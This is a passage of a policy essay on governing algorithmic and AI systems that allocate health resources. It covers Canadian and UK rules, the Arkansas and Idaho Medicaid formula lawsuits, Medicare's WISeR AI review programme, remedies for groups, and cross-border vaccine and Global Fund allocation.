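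### Canadian and British rules

Canada's directive covers *administrative decisions*, which are those that could affect a person's or business's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even when the software only produces a score or summary and an official makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by calling its system advisory. It also covers simple rule-based programs if they replace or assist human judgement. The directive would clearly cover a system that recommended approving or refusing someone's benefit.

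The directive excludes decisions that don't directly affect clients' rights, interests or privileges, so a yearly split between programmes probably falls outside it, as it does in Europe. The government suggests voluntary compliance for systems that support policy decisions. The directive also binds only about 97 federal institutions, while the provinces run most of Canada's health care.

For each system in scope, a department must complete an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers determine the system's impact level, and systems at level 2 or above also need review by outside experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The exemption for research and laboratory tests doesn't cover pilots that affect real clients,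 so a parallel run could be exempt, but limited use in five districts would not be.

The UK relies more on disclosure. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments publish a record of each tool that explains what it does, which data it uses and how people oversee it. The government made these records mandatory for central departments in 2024, and the requirement also applies to some arm's-length bodies. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions that affect the public, whether as individuals or as groups.

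A system that divided a national health budget would therefore probably need a British record, but would probably fall outside Canada's directive. The department writes the record itself, however, and can publish it without an independent test or a vote on the weights. It could truthfully write that the system "balances health and equity" without giving the 0.70. Canada's rules would be a better model for the audit, and Britain's for deciding which systems to include.

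### Two checklists and what they would catch

*Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed, 2026) gives public health agencies a more detailed guide. It covers an agency's strategy, data and public engagement, and its oversight of each system from design to retirement. Its questions include who is accountable if an AI-supported decision causes harm, and who decides to shut a system down. Zahid and colleagues also recognise that choosing an objective is a political and ethical decision.

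Some of its suggested targets would be useful in a contract. Technical, legal and ethical experts would review every system that influences decisions before it is used, and its performance would be reviewed at least four times a year afterwards. The agency would document a response to a safety-critical incident within 72 hours. It would also decide in advance which results would lead to retraining, suspension or an outside review.

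Other targets are percentages of the agency's AI systems. At least 80% of all systems should have people assigned to govern them, and at least 60% of those aimed at whole populations should have involved a consultation. An agency with ten population-wide systems could meet both targets without assigning anyone to govern the most important one, which divides its budget, or consulting anyone about it. That system should always have both people assigned to govern it and a consultation.

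The evidence for the framework is also thin. Nine experts rated the relevance of its parts, and the four areas averaged between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 means that every expert gave a high rating. Zahid and colleagues also report that every practice passed a stricter test, with a ratio of at least 0.78. But only seven of the nine experts rated some practices highly, which under the usual formula gives a ratio of (7 − 4.5) ÷ 4.5 = 0.56. Unless the team used separate ratings for this test, those practices failed it. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that no agency has yet tried the framework.

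The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has written a checklist for governments rather than individual agencies. The 42 questions in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) include whether a country has a way to assess fairness, clear accountability, and a method of measuring whether AI tools still work after approval. A government can use the checklist to find what it lacks, such as an oversight body for AI in health, which only 18% of member countries are establishing.

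But the OECD calls the checklist a prompt, not a set of requirements, and leaves specific applications such as public health for possible future work. The checklist's "agreed objectives" are a country's vision and action plan for AI in health, not the formula that an optimiser maximises. A government could answer yes to every question without having tested how its allocations would change if a weight in that formula were 0.65 instead of 0.70.

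## Explanations, appeals and responsibility for harm

An audit may find a fault only after someone has lost care because of it. A disabled woman whose help at home is cut from 40 hours a week to 23, for example, needs *notice* before the cut begins, so that she can object or make other arrangements. She needs a *reason* she can check, such as an assessor's belief that she can now dress herself. She also needs a *hearing* before someone who can change the result, and a *remedy* that restores her hours, because money paid two years later won't help her get out of bed in the meantime. One named body must be answerable to her, or the agency and the software company can each refer her to the other.

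Arkansas and Idaho both used formulas to limit home care for disabled people on Medicaid, and the lawsuits that followed show what happens without most of these protections.

### Arkansas changes who decides

Until 2016, a nurse in Arkansas visited each applicant, asked questions and decided how many hours of help they would get. From January 2016 the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a formula then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, according to *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which fought the change in court. Each group came with a fixed number of hours. Nurses still did the interviews but no longer decided the hours, which is a narrower change than the replacement of nurses by algorithms that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe.

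Seven people sued in January 2017, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). For someone on the old maximum of 56 hours a week, a cut of that size would leave about 32. According to Midpage's digest of the same ruling (2017), people went without food, stayed in soiled clothing, missed treatments and ran a greater risk of falling.

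A judge stopped the cuts for the seven plaintiffs within two weeks. The state Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017, agreeing that the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm and didn't have to go through the agency's appeals first. In May 2018, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' timeline, the lower court barred the formula statewide until the department adopted it properly. By then the formula had been in use for more than two years.

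The court imposed the statewide ban on the narrow ground that the department's public notice of the proposed rule didn't explain that it was changing how it assessed people. The court did not decide that the formula gave people too little care, so the department could try again with a better notice. Instead, the department went to the legislature for an emergency rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that in 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned a contempt order against the department, and that Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented the ban.

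### The records behind Idaho's formula

The Idaho case examined the software in more detail. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities were getting care at home or in the community, each with a yearly budget. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the state set it. An assessor recorded how much help the person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet, and the software attached a dollar amount to each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made adjustments for her other answers. Her care plan had to fit within the resulting budget.

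In a complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), a civil liberties group, the plaintiffs alleged unexplained cuts of up to 42%, made by a method that the state treated as secret.

Litigation forced the state to reveal how it had built the formula. Officials began with 3,512 past records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nobody, or missing or impossible entries, including one person's budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The department argued that this was a large enough sample. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and noted that one region was substantially underrepresented. A larger sample with the same gap would still have been biased if the missing people had different needs.

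The department's own staff estimated that the formula would give too little to between 10% and 15% of participants, which is 360 to 540 people. Hundreds of participants could have gone short even though, as the department pointed out, the average participant spent less than their budget. The department also knew that the formula needed recalibrating every year and hadn't done it, partly because lawyers had advised it to stop testing during the lawsuit, when testing could have shown whether the plaintiffs were right.

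An appeal process might have caught many of these errors. At one time staff would reconsider a budget on request, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, but the department had abolished that step. What remained was much weaker:

- A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the law nor the department defined, and didn't have to explain a refusal.
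- A hearing officer could send a case back but couldn't change the budget.
- Participants couldn't use the assessment booklet as evidence, because its publisher held the copyright, although a few points in it could move a budget by thousands of dollars.
- Some 859 participants had no guardian and no close relative at home, and the department didn't specifically pay anyone to help them appeal.

In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already found one of the state's notices inadequate because it didn't tell people why their budgets had fallen. In March 2016 the district judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their right to due process. He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans: to let people use the booklet in appeals, to find each of them a suitable representative,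 to define "health and safety", and to improve the formula and test it regularly. He did not set anyone's budget, and he rejected the argument that the state must ignore its spending limits.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) approved a partial settlement that gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the budget method. Replacing the formula has been much harder. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still had no fair replacement when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process. The court's most useful act may have been the early, simple step of restoring budgets to their level before July 2011 and keeping them there while the dispute continued.

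### WISeR, Medicare's AI review programme

The formulas in Arkansas and Idaho were little more than tables, but Medicare's newer programme, WISeR, uses AI and machine learning. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, launched it in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services, including skin substitutes for wounds, steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient (prior authorization) or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. One private company handles the reviews in each state.

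CMS has serious reasons to check these services. Medicare spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, and the average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, according to KFF figures in the Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Unnecessary operations can also injure patients. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the coverage rules haven't changed, that emergency care is excluded, that companies should normally reply within 72 hours, and that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

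The critics' strongest point is that CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert. As safeguards, CMS audits decisions, can drop an inaccurate company, and doesn't pay for refusals overturned on appeal. The company also bears the cost of reviewing every resubmitted request. But low scores for quality reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS (EFF, 2026).

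If a company's share were 10% (an invented figure), refusing a $1,000 injection would earn it $100, or $90 after the largest deduction, while approving the injection would earn it nothing. A wrong refusal therefore earns the company money unless somebody appeals successfully or the auditors find enough errors to end the contract. In effect, the company has a second objective, averting spending, alongside the official one of reducing inappropriate care. Refusing care that a patient needs can serve the second objective but not the official one.

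Appeals may also be rarer than they should be. Patients and doctors can appeal a denied claim, but a claim exists only once the patient has had the treatment. A patient who goes without an injection because they can't risk having to pay for it has no claim to appeal. Their doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a reviewer, but only if the doctor has time.

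### Approvals, delays and what they show

In Texas, the companies initially approved about 62% of early requests, and 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals, according to Washington Post figures in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90%. The comparison is a little unfair because CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing, and the figures cover one state and a short period.

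EFF's documents show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington state, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In April nearly 100 patients of the University of Washington's medical system were waiting for back injections because of the programme, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). Many of these harms came from a rushed launch and could shrink with better software. Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, warned CMS a month before the launch that its system was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the system was ready.

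The best evidence of the programme's effect compares the six states with the rest of the country. From January to June 2026, use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, who co-wrote the study, said it couldn't yet show whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care. That is the main question, and measuring savings won't settle it, because losing either kind of care would count as a saving.

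CMS has acknowledged some of the problems. It postponed two of the services in April, and within three months of the launch it had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. It also plans to exempt doctors who get approval for 90% of at least ten requests, according to the National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). That could be difficult in a state where 62% of requests are approved at first.

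Congress has not stopped the programme. In May the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, decided that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress as a rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejects the health department's claim that the notice was only guidance, but doesn't assess whether the programme works. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, according to the National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). Senate Republicans defeated a repeal over the summer. In early November the programme was still running and CMS planned to add services. A 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as candidates.

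### What a human reviewer can and can't correct

A good reviewer can catch errors in a single case. An Arizona doctor told CBS News that one refusal discussed a patient's mid-back when the request was for a neck injection. An Oklahoma radiologist had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. Doctors suspect that AI made these mistakes. The head of Humata, Oklahoma's contractor, says he hasn't heard of any AI hallucinations. A hurried person could have made the same errors, but anyone who read the file carefully should have noticed them.

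Reviewers overrule systems at very different rates. Idaho's staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Physicians in Texas raised the approval rate from 62% to 84%, reversing about 58% of the initial refusals (22 ÷ 38). Yet officials in Sierra Leone hardly ever changed the proposed shares of medicines, and doctors using the American cost-based score corrected little of its bias. The rates probably differ because the reviewers saw different things. In Idaho and Texas, someone had already been refused or had complained, so the reviewer had one case and a reason to doubt the decision, while the officials in Sierra Leone had a long list and no complaints.

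A rule that a clinician must review every refusal also leaves open how long each review takes. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 20,000 refusals in three months would take 5,000 hours, enough work for about ten full-time clinicians. At one minute each, a single clinician could do it with time to spare and still comply with the rule. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. TechTarget reports that their organisation thinks human review works only if reviewers have enough time and the authority to override the AI. A contract could specify the time and the authority, and the operator could publish the median time per case.

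A reviewer couldn't fix the objective even with an hour for each case. The region's objective might give no weight to chronic pain, and the optimiser might then cut a pain clinic from 400 places to 250. If the patient who is 251st in line asks for a review, the reviewer will have no error to correct, because her records are accurate and the software applied the formula correctly. Giving her a place would take it from the 250th patient. Only giving pain more weight would help them both, but the reviewer has no power to change the weight, and one patient's file is little reason to change it.

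Reviews at the end of the process can still reveal a bad objective if somebody tallies the results. When staff raise 62% of the budgets they review, the formula is probably wrong, and the same error will affect people who never complained. If Idaho's formula underfunded 540 people and one in five of them won an appeal, 432 would still have too little. The operator should have to report reversals by cause every few months, and the objective holder should have to respond when many reversals share a cause.

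### Harm without a known victim

Moving money between programmes makes all of this harder, because nobody receives a refusal. Suppose 5,000 people use the region's mental health services, and 500 of them (10%) normally need hospital treatment in a year. The system moves money from these services to road safety, and the next year 600 people need hospital treatment. A rise of 100 is too large to be chance, and if similar districts without the cut saw no change, the cut very likely caused it.

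But nobody can say which 100 people would have stayed well. For any one of the 600, the chance that the cut was responsible is 100 ÷ 600, or about 17%. Civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more probably than not caused the harm, so all 600 could sue and lose, even though the cut harmed 100 of them.

The people who benefit are just as anonymous. Some drivers in the region are alive because of a new guard rail and will never know it. The council may have seen the forecast of 100 extra admissions and decided that the lives saved on the roads justified them. So the loss alone doesn't prove that anyone did wrong. The group would also need to show a fault, such as a bad forecast, a formula that the software misapplied, a required consultation that never happened, or a weight that the council can't defend.

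### Remedies for a whole group

*Judicial review*, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, can protect everyone affected by a cut through one case, and nobody has to prove that the cut caused their own admission to hospital. The court can also freeze an allocation while it hears the case, as happened in Idaho, but if the budget is fixed, this delays the programmes that were due to gain. As the Arkansas and Idaho cases show, courts are much more willing to correct a missing notice or an unreliable calculation than to choose a weight, and a government can often adopt the same policy again by the right procedure.

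An *ombudsman*, an official who investigates complaints about public bodies, doesn't charge complainants and can notice when 40 people in one district have the same problem. This helps people who lost a service gradually and never received a decision letter they could appeal. Most ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, so the law should at least require the council to reply publicly by a deadline.

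A *legislative inquiry* can ask whether the objective is right, a question courts avoid. It can summon the minister, the operator and the people who lost care, and it can end with a vote to change the weights. But it depends on politics. WISeR's opponents lost the vote even though they won the legal argument about whether the notice was a rule.

Affected groups could also have a *right to demand a rerun*. A patients' organisation, or perhaps 500 residents, could request one change to the data, an estimate or a weight. The operator would then have 30 days to run the system again and publish the old and new budgets side by side. In Idaho, people in the underrepresented region could have asked for a rerun with their missing records restored.

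The council's response should depend on what the rerun changed. If corrected records would have given mental health $250,000 more, the council should restore that money, and a reserve of 3% of its $10 million budget would cover it without cutting another programme midyear. A rerun with a different weight can show who loses under the approved weight and how much, but not that the approved weight was wrong, so the council would owe the group a reasoned answer rather than automatic repayment. Drug companies and well-organised charities would probably make the most requests. Limiting each group to one a year would help, as would letting the ombudsman make requests for people who have no organisation.

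This right would be useless if the method were secret, so Idaho's settlement, which lets outsiders inspect the calculation, matters elsewhere too. Rerunning the calculation would also let outsiders test it.

### Who answers for which failure

Responsibility should fall on whoever had the power to prevent the failure, and the contract should record who that is before the system runs, so that an injured person doesn't have to work it out. In Idaho, the legislature had written the "health and safety" test, a contractor had hired the assessors and a publisher controlled the booklet, but the court ordered the department to fix all of it. An allocation system could follow the same rule, with the public body restoring the care and then recovering the cost from its contractors.

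| Failure | Who answers | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| The objective leaves out a kind of suffering or gives a group too little weight | Objective holder | A public explanation, a rerun with other weights, and a new decision |
| The objective holder knowingly accepted the harm for a larger benefit elsewhere | Objective holder | The forecast it relied on and its reasons, with an answer at the next election or review |
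| The operator's pay rewards refusals or cheap care | Objective holder, if it approved the contract | A new payment formula and a check of past refusals |
| The code doesn't match the approved formula | Developer | A correction and the cost of restoring lost care |
| Poor data or a bad proxy makes some people look healthier than they are | Developer, or the operator if it supplied the data and hid the faults | A rebuilt model and a rerun for everyone affected |
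| People get no notice, a late decision or one that relies on someone else's records | Operator | The previous level of care until it makes a proper decision |
| Nobody recalibrates the system or acts on repeated reversals | Operator | Immediate testing, with the results made public |
| A reviewer with enough time and authority approves an obvious error | Reviewer | A fresh decision by someone else, and retraining or removal for repeated errors |
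| A reviewer has one minute per case or can't change the result | Operator | More reviewers, real powers and a second look at earlier cases |
| An audit misses a fault that its agreed tests should have found | Auditor | A repeat audit by another team and a published account of the mistake |
| The operator withholds code or records from the auditor | Operator | Full access, and suspension of the system until it provides it |

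## Allocating health resources across borders

A treaty organisation, an aid fund or a group of neighbouring countries could also use an allocation system, but no single government would control its objective.

Countries have very different health budgets, so they have different thresholds for what they will pay per QALY. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rich country will pay $40,000 and a poor one $500. If a shared system counts every QALY equally, $40,000 buys 1 QALY in the rich country and 80 in the poor one, so an optimiser would move most of the rich country's health budget abroad. If the system instead converts QALYs into money at each country's own threshold, a QALY in the rich country counts 80 times as much and no money moves. Few voters in the rich country would accept the first rule, and the second would be hard to justify to people in the poor one. Cross-border bodies mostly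 avoid the choice by dividing only what governments have already given them.

Countries record illness and deaths with very different accuracy. Each government has legal authority over its own health service, so a shared body can offer or withhold money but can't order a ministry to spend it in a particular way. Voters can't remove a shared objective either. Within one country, a parliament can decide how much weight an objective should give the poorest fifth of a region, but two countries have no common parliament, and the larger one could win every joint referendum.

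### Four million doses

Suppose two countries need a vaccine, and there are 4 million doses, each protecting one person. Country A has 10 million people. Every 1,000 doses there avert 2 deaths, and each person saved lives another 10 years. Country B has 30 million people. Every 1,000 doses there avert 1.5 deaths, but its patients are younger, and each person saved lives another 25 years.

| Rule | Doses for A | Doses for B | Deaths averted | Life years saved |
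|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avert the most deaths | 4 million | 0 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Save the most life years | 0 | 4 million | 6,000 | 150,000 |
| Equal shares per head | 1 million | 3 million | 6,500 | 132,500 |

A's government can truthfully object that sending every dose to B loses 2,000 lives, and B's government can truthfully object that sending every dose to A loses 70,000 years of life. Better data on the vaccine wouldn't settle which loss is worse. Equal shares aren't the best option on either measure, but both governments could defend them at home because each country gets one dose for every ten residents.

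The extreme results depend on every dose within a country doing the same amount of good, but most countries would vaccinate the people at highest risk first. Suppose A's first million doses avert 4 deaths per 1,000 and its next 3 million avert 1.33, which leaves its average at 2, while B's doses still avert 1.5. Giving 1 million doses to A and 3 million to B, which is also the equal split, then averts the most deaths (8,500) and saves the most life years (152,500). These figures are unusually convenient, but they show why a shared system should estimate the benefit of each successive batch before governments argue about which rule is fair.

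### What COVAX promised and delivered

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the vaccine organisations Gavi and CEPI launched COVAX in 2020. Countries would first receive vaccine doses in proportion to population until each had enough for 20% of its people, and WHO would then take account of risk. The proportional rule needed little data and gave every government a reason to join.

COVAX aimed to have 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, restricted exports in spring 2021. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, many of them too late for the worst waves of infection. The shortfall and delays were mainly due to a lack of supply, which a better allocation formula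 would not have fixed.

The formula itself was flawed because it ignored vaccines that countries had obtained elsewhere. The Associated Press reported that in June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than twice as many as it sent to the whole of Africa that month. Britain had paid to take part and was entitled to its share, although most British adults had already had a first dose. An optimiser with the same objective would have made the same shipments faster. WHO changed the method that October to favour countries with few other supplies.

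### The Fair Priority Model and its critics

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed a different rule in *Science* in September 2020. They argued that countries with different needs should not receive equal shares. Their Fair Priority Model allocates vaccines in three phases. The first gives priority to countries where each dose would prevent the most years of life lost, the second adds poverty and economic damage to the criteria, and the third favours countries where the virus is spreading fastest.

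In the example, the first phase favours B, where 1,000 doses save 37.5 life years, compared with 20 in A. Like many DALY studies, the model measures lost years against one standard life expectancy for all countries, so a low local life expectancy does not reduce a country's claim. If the standard table gave people of the relevant age in B 35 more years of life, rather than the local 25, B's doses would count as saving 210,000 years.

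One objection is that counting years gives older people less protection, and A's government would have to explain this to the families of 8,000 people. A practical objection is that the model needs a forecast of deaths averted in each country, made months ahead and during an epidemic, when even good forecasts are often wrong. The model can also send fewer doses to a country that has controlled the virus through burdensome restrictions, and a government that expects no doses has little reason to pay into the scheme.

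In the debate over vaccine nationalism, the philosophers Kyle Ferguson and Arthur Caplan argued that governments have special duties to their own people, so some national preference is part of a just allocation. Emanuel and colleagues had also accepted a limited preference. Their original proposal let a country keep enough vaccine to hold transmission below the level at which an epidemic grows, but not more if others needed it badly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a government may keep, which a treaty could state as a number.

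### The Global Fund's formula

The Global Fund, which finances work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, uses a written formula to divide money between countries. According to a Global Fund board paper, the formula is meant to achieve the most impact by concentrating money on places with the highest disease burden and the lowest economic capacity. It is an example of a cross-border objective in use, although it isn't an AI system.

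Global Fund's *Description of the Grant Cycle 8 Allocation Methodology* (2026) sets out the calculation for 2026–2028. The fund first divides $10.783 billion between the diseases: 49.6% for HIV, 18.6% for tuberculosis and 31.8% for malaria. Within each disease, it then calculates:

country's share = (burden share × income factor) ÷ sum of that product across all eligible countries

The income factor is 1 for the poorest countries and falls towards 0 as national income per person rises. Suppose two countries share $100 million for malaria. One has 60% of the burden and a factor of 0.5, and the other has 40% and a factor of 1. Multiplying each country's burden share by its factor gives 0.3 and 0.4. Split in that proportion, the first country gets about $43 million and the poorer one about $57 million.

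The fund then caps each country's allocation at 7.5% of the total, about $809 million, and normally gives each funded disease programme at least $500,000. Money from other donors can change an allocation by up to 25%. The fund also softens sudden cuts compared with previous cycles. Staff then adjust the results for matters that the formula handles badly, such as gaps in coverage or the cost of working in dangerous places. They moved 1% of the total across diseases to protect malaria programmes in poorer countries.

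The formula allocates money by need, which is only a proxy for impact. If delivering mosquito nets costs twice as much in one country as in another with the same burden and income, the formula gives both the same amount, although the money protects half as many people in the first. Staff adjustments can correct for this, but they are harder for an outsider to check than the formula's arithmetic. All adjustments go to the board's Strategy Committee, but the full board hears only of those that change a country's disease programme by more than both $5 million and 15%. It would not hear of a $40 million cut to a $300 million programme, because that is a change of only 13%.

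The fund separates some of the powers involved. According to the Global Fund's *Board Decisions*, the board approves the method and the split between diseases, a committee sets the technical parameters, and the staff apply them. But donors decide how much money there is to divide. Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* reports that country allocations for 2023–2025 were $13.1 billion before the fund cut them by $1.43 billion. The new total is about 8% below that reduced figure.

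Djoko Kamgain (2026) argues in *Allocation letters confirm a Global Fund that is more constrained* that the fund's choices have also become more political, with sharper cuts for countries such as India, Guatemala and South Africa than for poorer countries that depend heavily on the fund. The fund's published priorities would produce the same pattern, so the cuts alone don't show that politics overrode the formula. The political decision may have come earlier, when the Strategy Committee set the technical parameters, including how steeply the income factor falls.

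### What the Pandemic Agreement would let WHO allocate

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, partly in response to unequal access to Covid vaccines, but it is not in force. Under the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), countries can't sign until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Negotiators missed the annex's original deadline of May 2026 and ended their ninth meeting on 13 November without a final text. They will hold three more sessions between January and March, aiming to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

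The annex is meant to get countries to quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in exchange for a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In July, richer countries wanted users to have anonymous access to sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries feared that they would hand over the data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines, since WHO can't enforce a contract against a company it can't identify. Negotiators were also still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases to include, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. In November, WHO reported progress on both access and benefits.

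The main text limits what WHO could allocate. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20% of their production as they make it, with at least 10% of production donated and the rest of WHO's share sold at affordable prices. "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces the article, which requires WHO's share to be distributed according to "public health risk and need", with particular attention to developing countries. If manufacturers made 20 million doses, the 20% target would give WHO the 4 million in the example, and governments and companies would agree on where the other 16 million went.

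"Risk and need" doesn't settle whether A or B should get priority. Each dose would prevent more deaths in A but save more years of life in B. Attention to developing countries would favor B if B is the poorer country, but the text doesn't specify by how much. Someone would have to turn the phrase into a formula, and would then have much of the control over how WHO's 20% is allocated.

The agreement expressly denies WHO authority over national health policy, including the power to change a country's laws or to order vaccination, lockdowns or travel bans. Countries should avoid stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed their expected needs and must consider setting aside some of their purchases for others, but they remain free to keep everything they buy. An allocation system run by WHO could therefore divide the pool but could not take doses from national stockpiles.

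### People whom the data leave out

Any of these rules can fail when poor countries lack complete records. Suppose B registers only half of the deaths that the vaccine could prevent. The vaccine would then avert 3 deaths per 1,000 doses in B, not the 1.5 that the records imply, so 4 million doses would avert 12,000 deaths. A system that used the records to minimise deaths would send every dose to A and save 4,000 fewer people than if it sent them all to B. Its results would still look good, because many of the extra deaths in B would go unregistered.

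WHO estimated in 2022 that the world had 14.9 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported 5.4 million Covid deaths. Its estimate for India was 4.7 million, about ten times the official count. India rejected the method, although a higher estimate could have strengthened its claim to vaccines. Governments may have political reasons to keep a number low even when a higher one would bring them more resources.

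Calculating equal shares takes less information but still depends on a count of residents. When COVAX was dividing doses by population, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had not held a full census since 1984. If an old census listed 25 million people in B instead of 30 million, B's share would fall from 3 million doses to about 2.86 million.

In *Navigating the global politics of artificial intelligence and healthcare*, Tucker writes that poor-quality electronic records, high costs and shortages of skilled staff hold back AI in low- and middle-income countries. Companies and researchers collect health data from poorer countries, which often lack access to the large collections held in richer ones. The European Health Data Space, established in 2025, will make it easier to share records within the EU but limit access from outside. Tucker warns that protecting national data in this way could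 shut out countries that lack the means to build their own collections.

A shared system should treat the number of unrecorded deaths as unknown, not as zero. If country B's benefit could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3 deaths averted per 1,000 doses, sending every dose to country A could lead to up to 4,000 more deaths than sending them all to B, while sending them all to B could lead to at most 2,000 more than sending them to A. That comparison favours B even though its recorded figure is lower. The operator could then pay for household surveys that ask about recent deaths, which would also help B's health service.

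Governments that want more doses would also have a reason to exaggerate their needs, so an independent body should make the estimates. The Global Fund reduces this problem for malaria by using average data from 2000–2004 in all but five countries. Nobody can now raise those figures by reporting more cases, and a country doesn't lose money by controlling malaria. However, the formula can miss later changes in where malaria is spreading.

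### Systems built abroad

The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) argues that health AI built abroad can weaken a country's ability to govern itself. Its example is Babylon Health, a British company that offered AI symptom checks and ran services in Rwanda. The company's collapse in August 2023 disrupted care for about 2.8 million people. Rwandans could vote for their government, but the service ended because of a foreign company's finances and contracts.

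The essay argues more broadly that triage and allocation software contains value judgements that patients usually can't learn about or challenge. It calls for public control of health data, institutions that can act on challenges, and democratic scrutiny before a government buys such a system. The argument is strongest where a country depends on one supplier, because its parliament may have no practical way to change a weight.

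Babylon is imperfect evidence about foreign systems because it provided care rather than dividing national budgets, and a Rwandan company could also have gone bankrupt. A foreign system can leave decisions to the local government. Sierra Leone's government kept the right to override proposed shipments of medicines, though its officials hardly used it. Where the code was written seems less important than whether the government can inspect the objective, change it and keep the service running without the supplier.

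Self-determination also doesn't settle how to share resources between countries. A's voters might decide to keep all 4 million doses, and B's voters would have no say. The principle supports B's right to decide which of its own residents to vaccinate first, but it gives A's government an equally good argument for ignoring B. A fair rule between them needs some obligation that neither electorate can cancel at will.

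### Who could hold a shared objective

| Holder | Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Governments, usually with one vote each | Poorer countries have a real say | Slow, and it can rarely compel a government |
| Fund's board | Donors and recipients | It controls money and can publish a formula for dividing it | Donors can reduce the amount |
| Regional union | Member governments, sometimes with a common parliament and court | Members can enforce shared rules | People outside the region don't count |
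| National systems with shared limits | Each government, within agreed limits | Voters still know whom to blame at home | The limits may cover only a small share of supplies |

The Pandemic Agreement would give each country one vote, so A and B would have equal power although B has three times as many people. The Global Fund's board has 20 votes, ten for donors and ten for recipient countries and civil society, and a decision needs two-thirds of each group. This rule protects recipients from being outvoted but also lets a few donors block a proposal. Even without a veto, a large donor can have influence because it can give less next time. The board approved this year's decision on the fund's smaller pool for priority projects. In *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*, Djoko Kamgain (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the United States did not support it.

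The European Union took a regional approach in 2021, buying Covid vaccines jointly and offering members shares in proportion to population. Some countries declined part of their share of the more expensive vaccines and later ran short. In April, 19 governments gave up part of an early delivery to help five others, but Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovenia did not. This sharing was voluntary even among close allies with a common parliament, which suggests that a global body would struggle to require much more.

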